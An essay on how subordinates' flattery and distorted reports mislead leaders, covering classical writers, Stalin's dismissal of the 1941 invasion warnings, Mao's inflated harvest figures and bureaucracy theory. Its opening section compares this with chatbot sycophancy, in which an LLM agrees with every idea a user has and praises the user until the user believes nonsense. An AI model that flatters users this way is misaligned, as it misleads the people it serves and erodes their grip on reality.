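# Yes-man psychosis: how subordinates' flattery and silence mislead leaders, and the comparison with AI sycophancy

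## What yes-man psychosis means, and the older writers who described it

Yes-man psychosis is a recent name for a condition in which leaders supposedly lose touch with reality and act on false beliefs because their subordinates agree with everything they say. A yes-man here is a subordinate who reports or recommends whatever he thinks his superior wants, regardless of the evidence. The complaint is more than two thousand years old. Greek, Chinese and Italian authors wrote about rulers whom flattery had cut off from the facts, and twentieth-century historians, economists and psychologists took up the subject to explain famines, military disasters and failed companies.

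The word "psychosis" is the new part of the term and comes from a comparison with chatbots. By 2025 people were using "AI psychosis" or "LLM psychosis" for delusions that formed or grew worse during long conversations with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These terms use "psychosis" loosely. Clinicians usually use it for a group of serious symptoms that includes delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thoughts, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. "Yes-man psychosis" does not imply that a flattered leader hallucinates.

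### The post of August 2025

johnswentworth (2025) proposed the name in *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*, a roughly one-page post published on 25 August on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. The post starts with LLM psychosis, in which a chatbot agrees with each of a user's ideas and calls the user brilliant, and the user ends up believing whatever nonsense the exchange produces. Middle managers and advisers have long had a reputation for the same behaviour, so perhaps they have the same effect on the people they serve.

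The proposed mechanism works over years. A chief executive or president tends to keep people who agree and say pleasant things, and to let go of those who disagree and say unpleasant ones. (Users do something similar when they keep choosing AI models that flatter them.) Eventually, the people who remain offer praise when the leader needs information, and the leader believes them. The post describes a chief executive surrounded by charts that are optimistic, consistent with one another and basically false. Its central example, Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, is contested.

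The writer finds this model plausible but offers no data for it. The evidence for the chatbot half of the comparison was also weak at the time. Two weeks later, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025), described the evidence as anecdotal and said it was unclear whether the condition existed at all. The mechanism therefore has to be judged without support from the chatbot comparison.

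One reader who commented on the post suggested that people who hear less criticism become more sensitive to what is left. If so, each time a leader dismisses a critic, he becomes more likely to dismiss the next one. The same reader found it odd that most chief executives fall for sycophancy even though they worked their way up, saw it from below and knew it was bad. Another reader answered that a leader's own record misleads him. Colleagues were more likely to support his good ideas than his bad ones, so when he looks back, it seems to him that his ideas always work if people give them a chance.

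Much of the theory behind the post comes from John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel who invented the term "OODA loop", short for observe, orient, decide, act. In the loop, a person or group that has to keep up with changing surroundings takes in what is going on, fits it into a picture of the situation, chooses what to do, acts, and then observes the result. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) recounts that Boyd used the phrase for years, nearly always when talking about operating "inside" an opponent's loop, but defined it on paper only in his last work, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, a short set of slides he finished in January 1996. Boyd argued there that without such loops we cannot observe, decide, or adapt to a changing reality.

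A leader who sees everything through yes-men has lost the first step, observation. The organisation keeps acting, but does much the same thing whatever happens outside. In the post's account of Boyd's ideas, such an organisation is "dead", like a rock or a log.

The post leaves out a complication in Boyd's diagram. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes a sketch with orientation at the centre, shaped by genetic heritage, culture, past experience and new information, and a path of "implicit guidance and control" running from orientation back to observation. What people already believe steers what they look at, so a leader can lose sight of what is happening even when the staff are honest.

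johnswentworth uses the idea of the dead organisation to work out what he thinks happens to large organisations by default. Such an organisation finds a niche and grows. Its leaders then have the time and money to choose the people around them, but most lack the discipline to choose well, and perception fails. The organisation may carry on for decades if its niche hardly changes, but it collapses when something happens that calls for a different response. The theory is hard to test by outcomes, because a dead firm may thrive by luck and a bankrupt one may have seen the danger but had no way out. Evidence has to come from what people told the leader and what the leader made of it.

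### Reports, staff and beliefs

The single name covers several things that can happen separately, and each calls for its own evidence.

Subordinates may distort their reports when they face an incentive gradient, meaning that they can expect more reward or less punishment as a report moves from what is true to what is welcome. This can happen even if the leader did not hand-pick the staff. An honest engineer with a mortgage may make a forecast look better than it is if the last person who brought a bad one lost her job.

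A leader may also fill the staff with people who agree. These advisers need not lie, because they sincerely share the leader's view, but the leader hears no other. Protecting dissenters would help the nervous engineer but would not solve this problem, because no one on the staff disagrees.

The leader's own belief is a further matter, and it does not follow automatically from the state of the reports or the staff. Someone who knows that the staff are frightened can discount what they say, and someone with sound reports on the desk can leave them unread. When somebody claims that yes-men ruined a ruler or a company, four questions keep these things apart:

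1. Did subordinates distort their reports?
2. Did the leader lack other sources?
3. Did the leader believe the reports?
4. Did that belief drive the decision?

In a full case of yes-man psychosis, subordinates distort what they tell a leader, and the leader depends on them for that information, believes it, and makes a decision because of it. Suppose a chief executive builds a factory that then stands idle, and her sales staff had inflated the forecasts. That meets the first condition, but the others could still fail. If her bank had sent her a gloomier estimate, she did not depend on the staff. If she privately cut every number they gave her by a third, the inflation may not have fooled her. If she built the factory to collect a subsidy, she would have built it whatever she thought about sales.

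Some of these questions are harder to answer than others. False reports leave written records, and so do warnings the leader received from elsewhere. What the leader believed often goes unrecorded, and people who have made a disastrous decision have reasons to misdescribe what they believed. The last question is harder still, because it is about what the leader would have done with better information.

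### Praise from frightened people

Xenophon, a pupil of Socrates who died in 354 BC, described much of this problem in *Hiero*, an imagined conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides asks Hiero, who was once a private citizen, how the two lives compare. He supposes that a tyrant's life is more pleasant, partly because courtiers praise everything he does and says, and nobody abuses him to his face. Hiero answers that silence gives no pleasure to a man who knows that the silent people wish him ill, and that praise gives none when it sounds like flattery. Simonides concedes that the sweetest praise comes from people who are free.

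Xenophon's Hiero complains about a lack of information as much as a lack of pleasure. He says that a private man can take a kindness from someone he loves as a sign of affection, because nothing compels it, but a tyrant cannot, because people who serve him out of terror imitate affection as closely as they can. Plots against tyrants, he says, come most often from those who make the greatest show of loving them. He also says that services offered out of fear "are not honours", since people stand up and make way for a man they fear, and bring presents to a man they hate when they expect him to harm them.

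A little probability makes the point exact. Praise tells a ruler something only if people who approve of him are likelier to praise him than people who do not. When he hears praise, he should multiply his odds that the speaker approves by the ratio

P(praise | approval) / P(praise | disapproval).

The ratio may be large among free people, but everybody at Hiero's court praises him, so both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. The tyrant therefore learns almost nothing from a courtier's praise, and hearing it from a hundred more courtiers would not change that.

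Hiero also sees little for himself. Private citizens travel to festivals and foreign cities, but he stays at home because he would be weaker than the crowd and might lose his throne while he was away. This bears on the second question, because a ruler who is afraid to go among his subjects loses the obvious way to check what his courtiers tell him.

Yet Hiero does not suffer from yes-man psychosis. He believes hardly a word of what he hears. Fear has left him ignorant, he knows it, and it makes him so wretched that he thinks a tyrant has more to gain than anyone from hanging himself. But ignorance of this kind is a different condition from delusion, and it leads to different mistakes: a ruler who discounts all loyalty alike will also discount the loyalty that is real. (The dialogue is fiction, set about a century before Xenophon's death. It is good evidence for what an intelligent Greek thought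 about tyranny and very little for what went on in Syracuse.)

Around AD 100, the Greek biographer and moralist Plutarch explained why rulers believe their flatterers in his essay *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He argued that self-love makes each of us his own first and greatest flatterer, so we readily welcome an outsider who confirms what we already wish to think. On this view, the yes-man doesn't need to be a skilled liar, because he only has to agree with what the ruler already wants to believe. Some fourteen centuries later, Niccolò Machiavelli made the same observation in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, writing that men take such pleasure in their own affairs, and deceive themselves about them so thoroughly, that they can hardly defend themselves against flatterers.

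### What a ruler might do about it

Han Feizi, a prince of the Chinese state of Han in the third century BC, advised rulers to hide their desires and intentions, because ministers will reshape themselves to fit whatever a ruler shows. He was one of the main writers of the school that later scholars called Legalism. In his examples, a king of Chu liked slender waists, and many people in his capital starved themselves. Duke Huan of Qi liked unusual flavours, and his cook steamed his own son and served him to the duke.

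Han Feizi does not rely on concealment alone. He also requires the minister to speak first and say what he proposes to do. The ruler then gives him the task, compares the result with his words, and rewards or punishes him according to how well they match. Even a minister who achieves more than he promised is punished, because Han Feizi thought a gap between words and deeds did more harm than the extra achievement did good. Under these rules, a minister gains little by guessing what would please the ruler. But the scheme depends on results that the ruler can see and measure. Where he cannot, he has to rely on his own opinion of the minister, and guessing what would please him becomes useful again.

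Han Feizi also saw that a ruler may learn nothing more by asking more people. In one of his anecdotes, Duke Ai of Lu tells Confucius that he consults all his ministers, yet the state only becomes more disordered. Confucius replies that the ministers all repeat what the powerful Ji family says, so the duke could question everyone in the state and be no better off. In another, the whole court of Wei supports a plan for war. The philosopher Hui Shi warns the king that a doubtful question should divide his advisers about equally, and that if they all agree, he has lost the half who should have disagreed. When a leader's informants all depend on the same patron, asking more of them reveals practically nothing new.

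Plutarch thought a flatterer has no settled character and adapts to whoever he is with. He therefore advised a man who doubted an adviser to change his own opinion, praise what he had blamed the day before, and watch whether the adviser changed too. Plutarch said he had no use for a friend who nods whenever he nods, because his shadow does that better. The test is easy and fairly good at catching the plain yes-man, but it does not identify an adviser who sincerely agreed all along.

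Plutarch described a flatterer who is harder to detect because he also imitates a friend's frankness. This flatterer scolds his patron about his haircut or clothes but ignores his serious faults. Plutarch tells of one in the Roman senate who claimed to be speaking frankly, as a free man should, and told the emperor Tiberius that everybody faulted him for working too hard and neglecting his health, but nobody dared to say so. A leader who announces that he welcomes criticism can expect a good deal of this false frankness.

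According to Machiavelli, a prince seems to have to choose between being fooled by flatterers and being despised. His only defence against flatterers is to let people understand that the truth does not offend him. But when everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him, and he may not keep his state for long.

Machiavelli's solution is for the prince to pick some wise men and allow only them to tell him the truth, and only about the things he asks. He should ask about everything, listen patiently, and show anger if he finds that one of them has held something back. Then he should decide by himself and stick to the decision. Machiavelli's warning example is the emperor Maximilian, whose own envoy said that he took advice from nobody and yet never got his way. Maximilian kept his plans secret, so objections came out only once the plans were in motion, and the people around him then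 talked him out of them.

This remedy has two weaknesses. A prince who hears only about what he asks will not hear about a danger that never occurred to him. He also chooses the truth-tellers himself, which is where the leaders in the LessWrong post go wrong. Machiavelli saw the second problem but did not try to solve it. He wrote that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised, because his counsellors will each think of their own interests and he will not know how to correct them or see through them. The remedy therefore works best for princes who are already wise, though they need it least.

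### Potemkin's villages and the good tsar

Two of the most popular stories about deceived rulers need to be treated with care. One reader of the post wrote of dictators whose courtiers "physically build Potemkin villages around them". The phrase goes back to 1787, when Catherine II of Russia travelled south to see the lands that Grigory Potemkin governed for her, including newly annexed Crimea. Historians now think it is largely legend that he lined the route with pasteboard houses and moved the same peasants and cattle along it by night. The story owes much of its later fame to Georg von Helbig, a Saxon diplomat who had not been on the journey. Potemkin certainly decorated and staged what his guests saw, but he also had real towns and a real fleet to show them. Catherine's company included foreign ambassadors and the Austrian emperor Joseph II, none of whom owed Potemkin any favours.

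The Prince de Ligne, who travelled with Catherine the Great, called the tale of the pasteboard villages ridiculous. But he admitted that she took some half-built towns for finished ones, because she could not explore on foot as he could. Hiero had the same difficulty. This deception was much smaller than the one in the legend.

In the other story, the tsar is good and just, but his officials deceive him about what his people suffer. Historians of Russia call this belief naive monarchism. According to Notes from the Circus, a newsletter of American political commentary, the historian Daniel Field showed that it was not always naive. Peasants who rose against their landlords did so in the tsar's name, and professing devotion to him gave them some immunity from prosecution. It is hard to tell now whether a given peasant believed the tsar was innocent, since peasants who were only protecting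 themselves would have said the same things.

The newsletter, which is hostile to Donald Trump, finds the same tactic among Republicans in Congress in 2026. Senators Ted Cruz and Roger Wicker blamed bad advice for what they saw as softness towards Iran, and Representative María Elvira Salazar blamed it for what she saw as harshness towards immigrants. When advisers are blamed for both softness and harshness, and the president's own instincts never are, the explanation looks like a way to object to a policy without objecting to the man who chose it. Trump's own words don't fit well with the idea that he was misled. After reports that his top general had warned him about striking Iran, he said, "I am the one that makes the decision." Leaders also use the excuse. When a court ruled against most of his tariffs, Trump complained that the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, had given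 him bad advice about judges.

Such claims may sometimes be true. Some of Trump's advisers told the news site Axios that they no longer try to change his mind. The theory of yes-men predicts this silence, but it does not show that he was ignorant of anything they might have said. Ministers, generals and fallen leaders can all benefit from blaming bad information, so their later accounts are weak evidence on the first three questions unless documents from before the decision support them.

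## Stalin in 1941 and Mao in 1958 to 1961

Many documents survive from before the German invasion of 22 June 1941, which took Joseph Stalin by surprise. Historians also have harvest claims and grain accounts from Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which ended in the famine of 1959 to 1961, but much less evidence of what Mao believed while people starved. Subordinates had good reason to fear both men, who received reports that suited their plans. The cases differ most on the second of the four questions. Stalin had other sources and dismissed them, whereas Mao's government had closed most of the channels that could have brought him bad news.

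### The warnings before the invasion

In *What Stalin Knew* (2005), retired CIA officer David Murphy used three published collections of Soviet documents to work out which warnings reached Stalin. Steury (2006), reviewing the book for a CIA journal, concedes that the collections are selective and cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941.

Washington Examiner's *Stalin’s Blindness*, another review of Murphy, quotes an early warning from a source in Berlin, code-named Ariets, who reported on 29 September 1940 that Hitler meant to "resolve problems in the east in the spring of next year." The Soviet military attaché in Berlin, Vasily Tupikov, backed Ariets and later confirmed that Germany was moving large numbers of troops from west to east. On 26 March 1941 the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff expected Germany to attack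 Ukraine and the Baltic states in two or three months, and Germany attacked just under three months later. According to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew*, Britain and the United States also sent warnings, and Soviet agents in Eastern Europe noticed the millions of German soldiers heading towards the border.

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who ran Soviet military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, before Ariets sent his report, and the authorities shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit what Stalin already thought, and he prospered. Whatever the formal grounds for shooting Proskurov, an ambitious officer would have concluded that agreeing with Stalin was safer than telling him the truth.

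Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the NKVD, the security police, was a partial exception. His agents reported on German plans right up to the attack, yet he kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace only afterwards. Giving Stalin unwelcome news was therefore dangerous but not always fatal, and at least one service kept doing it.

### Deceived, or deceiving himself

HistoryNet recounts that Golikov wrote warnings off as British or German disinformation, so he often had no need to hide them. This distortion is subtler than a false report because the facts can still reach the leader. A message about German divisions in Poland stays in the file, but if it is labeled British disinformation, the leader reads it as evidence of a British plot and learns nothing about the divisions. Murphy also found that some intelligence never reached Stalin, and that Soviet military intelligence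 posts in Eastern Europe passed false reports to Moscow.

The Germans were also running a campaign to deceive Stalin, and Hitler personally directed part of it. Murphy reprints two secret letters in which Hitler claimed that he was moving troops east to keep them out of range of British bombers and to hide his preparations to invade Britain. He gave his word of honour as head of state that he would not attack the Soviet Union. Steury acknowledges that some people may question whether the letters are authentic, but he finds them hard to dismiss.

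Stalin was receptive because he was already convinced that Hitler would not turn east before settling his war with Britain. He also suspected that somebody was trying to trick him into a war. If he thought the British would arrange warnings whether or not Hitler planned to attack, he could learn as little about Hitler's plans from a warning as Hiero could learn about a courtier from his praise. Even 87 warnings were weak evidence if a single conspiracy could have produced most of them. Steury thinks each hint of an ulterior motive persuaded Stalin that the conspiracy was larger than he had supposed.

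Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Churchill and Roosevelt had an interest in setting Stalin against Hitler, and Steury calls a warning from Germany's own ambassador in Moscow "nothing short of bizarre". He also criticises Murphy for counting too many events as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to East Prussia in May 1941 may have had nothing to do with an attack. The true reports are easier to pick out when one knows that Germany invaded on 22 June. Still, suspicion of Churchill was no reason to distrust Soviet agents inside the German government or officers who could see the troops.

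Stalin used the intelligence he accepted mainly to avoid provoking Germany. He let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory and let German soldiers cross the border to scout. He also stationed much of his army close to the frontier, where the Germans broke through and encircled hundreds of thousands of men in the first phase of the campaign.

Historians disagree about why Stalin deployed those troops. Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin was rebuilding a damaged army while Germany was busy in the west, and hoped that troops on the border would deter an attack until the army was ready. A former Soviet staff officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims that Stalin was about to attack Germany. Few historians think the Soviet army was fit to do so, since it was badly supplied and short of officers after Stalin's purges. The chief of the German general staff did not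 expect a Soviet attack either, and remarked that one would be a favour to Germany.

Gorodetsky's reading makes the fourth question harder to answer. If Stalin knew that his army was not ready, he had a motive to avoid provoking Germany even if he thought an attack fairly likely, so better information might have changed less than one would hope. It would probably still have changed something, because fear of provocation is a poor reason to leave aircraft where the Luftwaffe could destroy them on the ground.

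Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. This is generous to Golikov, but the conclusion is sound, because Stalin also rejected Fitin's reports and the foreign warnings, which did not pass through Golikov. Stalin already held his belief when he got rid of an officer who would not support it and promoted one who would. Golikov made the mistake more comfortable, but Stalin would probably have made it without him.

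Hitler, unlike Stalin, really did have bad intelligence in the same campaign. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who claimed that a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, and that his army had already destroyed more than 34,000 Soviet ones. He said that knowing this beforehand would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway. He was defending his own decision, so his account may be unreliable. If it is accurate, better intelligence would not have stopped the invasion.

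### A harvest figure goes to Beijing

Mao began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. The party forced farmers into People's Communes, which left them little reason to work hard, and about 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958, many to make iron and steel. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths in the famine that followed. The estimates vary widely partly because researchers must use unreliable records to work out how many more people died than would have in ordinary years.

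Mao had shown officials what he wanted before the first harvest came in. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a series of party conferences in 1958 at which he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the leaders in charge of economic planning, for "rightist conservatism". Both had to confess their mistakes openly. Cautious provincial leaders, including Pan Fusheng in Henan, lost their posts, while Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of the Leap, entered the Politburo.

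On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare.) Hebei claimed 5,103 jin by the end of the month, and Qinghai claimed 8,585 in September. For rice, the record claim rose from 3,275 jin per mu in Fujian in July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September, or about 450 tonnes per hectare. Officials called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. The corrected national figures for 1958, 200 million tonnes of grain from 128 million hectares, give an average of about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

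No local official could safely stay out of the race to report bigger harvests. If the next county had claimed a huge harvest, an official who reported a truthful figure looked idle or, worse, conservative. Officials at every level faced the same pressure, so a province might add to totals that its counties had already inflated. Fan and colleagues compiled the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces claimed and the later corrected figures, which showed that every province had exaggerated.

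| Province | Claimed harvest, 1958 (million tonnes) | Actual harvest (million tonnes) | Claimed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Added together, the 22 provinces claimed about 417 million tonnes and had harvested about 186 million.

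The leaders in Beijing knew that the harvest reports were partly padded. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier responsible for agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that explicitly allowed for local exaggeration. He put the harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was 200 million. Tan had no honest figure to start from, so he couldn't tell how much to discount the reports.

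The number then travelled back down as a demand for grain. The state was the only legal buyer, and from 1955 to 1957 it had fixed each area's expected harvest and its deliveries for three years ahead on the basis of past yields. In 1958 it began to set deliveries by the harvest it expected in the coming year, so boasting about a field now had a price. Suppose that a village harvests H tonnes but claims k times as much, and that the state takes a share q of the claim. The village keeps

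H(1 − qk).

The state had usually taken nearly 30 per cent of the harvest. At that rate, a village that reported its harvest honestly would keep 70 per cent of its grain, one that reported double would keep 40 per cent, and one that reported three and a half times its harvest would owe more than it had grown. Beijing did not and could not collect at the full rate on the wildest claims. But in 1959, state purchases of grain rose by between 10 and 15 per cent even though the harvest fell by 15 per cent.

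Almost nothing in the system would have exposed the error. With private grain markets closed, rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The newspapers celebrated the records. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials usually staged what they saw. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and relied on local bureaus that answered to local party leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, later wrote that he had advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever their leaders wanted and keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

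Meanwhile, the leadership worried about where to store the grain. Mao proposed planting less, and the area planted with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Grain exports rose from 2.9 to 4.2 million tonnes over the same period.

### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

At a meeting of party leaders in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Leap's excesses and the false reporting of harvests. Mao purged him. Meng and colleagues call Peng the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues point out that his letter did not mention famine.

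The timing made the purge especially harmful. If the leaders had acted on what Peng told them in July, they could have lowered the quotas before the state collected grain that autumn, around November. Deaths peaked the following spring, in 1960. Instead, local officials saw a minister purged for questioning the figures, so they kept reporting high yields and began to hide deaths. It is hard to measure how much of this was due to Lushan, since the exaggeration was already enormous in 1958. In 1960 some officials reported modest falls in output, but none volunteered that people were starving in large numbers.

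Many of the same officials knew what was happening. They gave hungry villages grain from local stores without telling Beijing, as Li Xiannian, another vice premier, later acknowledged. This saved lives but made the government's record of its stocks false.

### What the famine studies found

Purges and promotions suggest that officials had a strong incentive to please Mao. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure it by comparing provinces whose leaders had different ranks in the party. The Politburo, which had about 20 members, ranked above the full members of the Central Committee, who ranked above the alternate members. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, explains why rank affected the incentive. Most of the Politburo had founded the party, gone on the Long March or fought as guerrillas before 1949, and outsiders found it very hard to join them. A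 full member therefore had little chance of further promotion, while an alternate member could still win the privileges of full membership by pleasing Mao.

Kung and Chen found that the ratio of excess grain procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces led by alternate members than in those led by full members. They associated this difference with 1.11 extra deaths per thousand people, and reported that the leader's rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

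These figures are now weak evidence. In a 2023 expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including inaccurate descriptions of some models and wrongly compiled indicators. The original data are unavailable. The editors referred readers to two later papers, one by Kung himself.

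That paper, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), compares officials who ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership. They should have been much alike apart from their status, so a difference in how much grain they collected is easier to attribute to ambition. The gap between alternate and full members was three times as large among these officials as among all members. Kung suggests that Mao had promoted a few radical but lower-ranked full members shortly before the Leap to show the others that promotion was possible. This design is better than a plain comparison of provinces, but it measures how much grain officials handed over, and an official can send too much grain to the capital without lying about the harvest.

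Meng and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone lying. They studied 19 provinces that held 77 per cent of China's population and suffered about 87 per cent of the famine deaths. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of about 2,329 calories each per day. They estimate that people needed 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so the famine must have come from uneven distribution. Mortality was also higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, which did not happen in other years.

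Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's quota in advance and could not adjust it to the harvest. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so planners used production figures from two or more years earlier. The planners also took a larger share from productive regions. In the paper's worked example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year Region A grows 250 tonnes and Region B grows 170. In a bad year, which comes one year in five, both grow 20 per cent less.

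The planner therefore expects 240 tonnes from A and 163 from B on average. To leave each region with about 134 tonnes, he takes 106 from A and 29 from B every year. In the bad year, A grows 200 tonnes and has 94 left, while B grows 136 and has 107 left. A, the more fertile region, starves, although the two regions together still have slightly more than the 200 tonnes they need.

This mechanism accounts for roughly 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. If that is right, a large part of the disaster could have happened even if every official had told the truth, because accurate reports would have arrived too late. The paper doesn't present this as an alternative to the explanation based on false reports. Exaggerated harvest figures would have raised the planners' expectations and made the quotas worse. Fixed quotas also made some sense in a country where dishonest reports were common, since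 local leaders gain less by lying about a harvest when the figure won't change what they owe.

Before the Leap, local leaders had often underreported their grain to keep some for their villages or themselves, and the government ran campaigns against hoarding. This helps explain why honest reports of shortage were received so badly in 1959. Some leaders argued that any shortfall must come from weak enforcement of the collective system.

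### What Beijing's grain transfers reveal

Fan and colleagues addressed the third question. They could not observe what officials knew, so they inferred it from what each level of government did with grain. The central government decided how much grain each province sent out. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to return to their own villages, which Fan and colleagues call sell-back grain. If the central government knew where people were hungry, it should have taken less from those provinces, and if provincial officials knew, they should have returned more.

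The study covers 1954 to 1966. For each year, it estimates how grain movements changed with the severity of the famine. It controls for population, rainfall and other factors, and for fixed differences between provinces and between years. The basic estimates below are for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955 to 1957 average.

| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Change in grain returned to villages (tonnes) |
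|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

After bad harvests in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that had suffered. Its demands did not respond reliably to shortfalls in 1959 and 1960, but they did again in 1961. Provincial officials were sending extra grain to their villages by 1959. The pattern is broadly similar whether the famine is measured by deaths or by the number of people from each birth year who survived to 1990. The study concludes that the provinces knew about the famine roughly two years before the centre did.

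The part of this argument about provincial officials is convincing. They had no reason to risk a penalty by returning grain to villages unless they knew that the villages needed it. The part about the central government rests on an assumption, stated openly in the paper, that Beijing would have sent help had it known. The same figures would be expected if Mao knew about the deaths and accepted them.

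A second difficulty is that the government changed the rules in 1958, fixing the provinces' net deliveries on the basis of 1957 levels. These fixed deliveries might explain its failure to respond in 1959 as much as ignorance does. The government had responded well in 1954 and 1956, but under the older system, in which it also managed grain within the provinces. The paper, a preliminary draft, does not fully separate these explanations.

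### What Mao knew

The strongest evidence that Mao believed in the surplus is the decision to sow less grain. A ruler willing to let peasants die for industry would have wanted as much grain as possible, to feed the cities and to sell abroad for machinery. Only someone who thought he had too much would cut the area sown by almost a tenth in one year. Exports are weaker evidence, because Mao could have allowed them out of either ignorance of the famine or indifference to it. China was still exporting 2.7 million tonnes of grain in 1960, when state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes that could have saved millions of people.

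There is much less doubt that Mao knew about the false reports themselves. Tan's estimate allowed for them in 1958, and Peng complained about them in 1959. Mao had grown up in a peasant family, and he thought some competition over records was good for morale. At a meeting in 1957, he had himself warned party members against what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants.

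Some local officials also reported grain shortages to the central government in 1959. It expressed concern and told them to find their own solutions. A few months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had grown worse. A government that wanted to know the truth could have sent someone to check, though it would have been natural to believe a report that ended the matter.

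Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would knowingly have accepted millions of deaths, because peasants were the party's base, famines had helped bring down Chinese dynasties, and he reversed most of his policies once the scale of the disaster was clear. These are arguments against a deliberate plan to starve people, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that Mao had good reason to suspect things were going badly and preferred not to find out how badly. Meng and colleagues describe Mao and his followers as unwilling to believe reports of low production, which would make them partly responsible for their own ignorance.

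On this evidence, Mao probably believed in late 1958 that China had far more grain than it did. This belief led China to sow less grain and export more in 1959. By the summer of 1959 he knew that the reports behind it were unreliable, and he punished the minister who complained about them. After that, it is harder to call him deceived. How much he knew about the deaths during the following winter remains unclear.

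The change came after a disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders had done everything they could to hide it, including stopping refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned of it only on 24 October 1960. He then told senior colleagues to visit the regions and asked his bodyguards to go back to their home villages and report what they saw.

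In 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his home area in Hunan and found out how much officials had inflated the harvest figures. China went from exporting grain to importing 5.8 million tonnes that year. At a party meeting in 1962 Mao faced more criticism than ever before, and Liu largely pushed him aside. Four years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, in part to remove Liu from power.

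## How bad news is lost on the way up: theory, experiments and the Challenger decision, 1960s to 1980s

Most employees who give a manager bad news risk an unpleasant meeting and perhaps missing a promotion, whereas an official who brought bad news to Mao could lose everything he had worked for. In the 1960s, American economists and psychologists began to study whether these smaller penalties also distort reports, and what happens when a report passes through several people who each face such a penalty.

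### Small exaggerations in a tall hierarchy

Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the American foreign service before he published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). In an Econlib summary of his work, Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson describe a process he called "whispering down the lane", after the children's game. Each person who repeats a message adds some error, and the total error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

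Tullock also expected the errors to lean towards what superiors want to hear. A company can judge employees partly by what they add to its profits, but a ministry sells nothing. Its supervisors therefore rely on their own opinions of the staff, which rewards flattery and conformity. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, applies the point to a president who reads a two-page memo condensed from the work of a vast number of intelligence staff. The memo's quality depends on each person's incentive to pass on what is true.

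In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) took a similar approach to large organisations that do not sell most of what they produce, from the Catholic Church to the Soviet planning agency. He assumed that officials look after their own interests at least part of the time. Some, whom he called climbers, want more power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. Others are loyal to a policy or an institution and may slant a report in its favour without feeling dishonest. In a hierarchy with many levels, leaders may therefore get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

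Suppose that a factory makes 100 machines and that its report passes through six officials on the way to a minister. Each official adds 10 per cent to the figure he receives. The minister reads

100 × 1.1⁶ ≈ 177.

Each official has told at most a small lie, adding an amount he could defend as rounding or optimism, and he may believe that the number he started from was sound.

If officials made honest mistakes instead, each as likely to take off 10 per cent as to add it, the expected figure would still be 100, and the errors would partly cancel when the minister added up reports from many factories. With a shared upward bias, the total from a thousand factories would still be 77 per cent too high, and its size might make the minister more confident in it.

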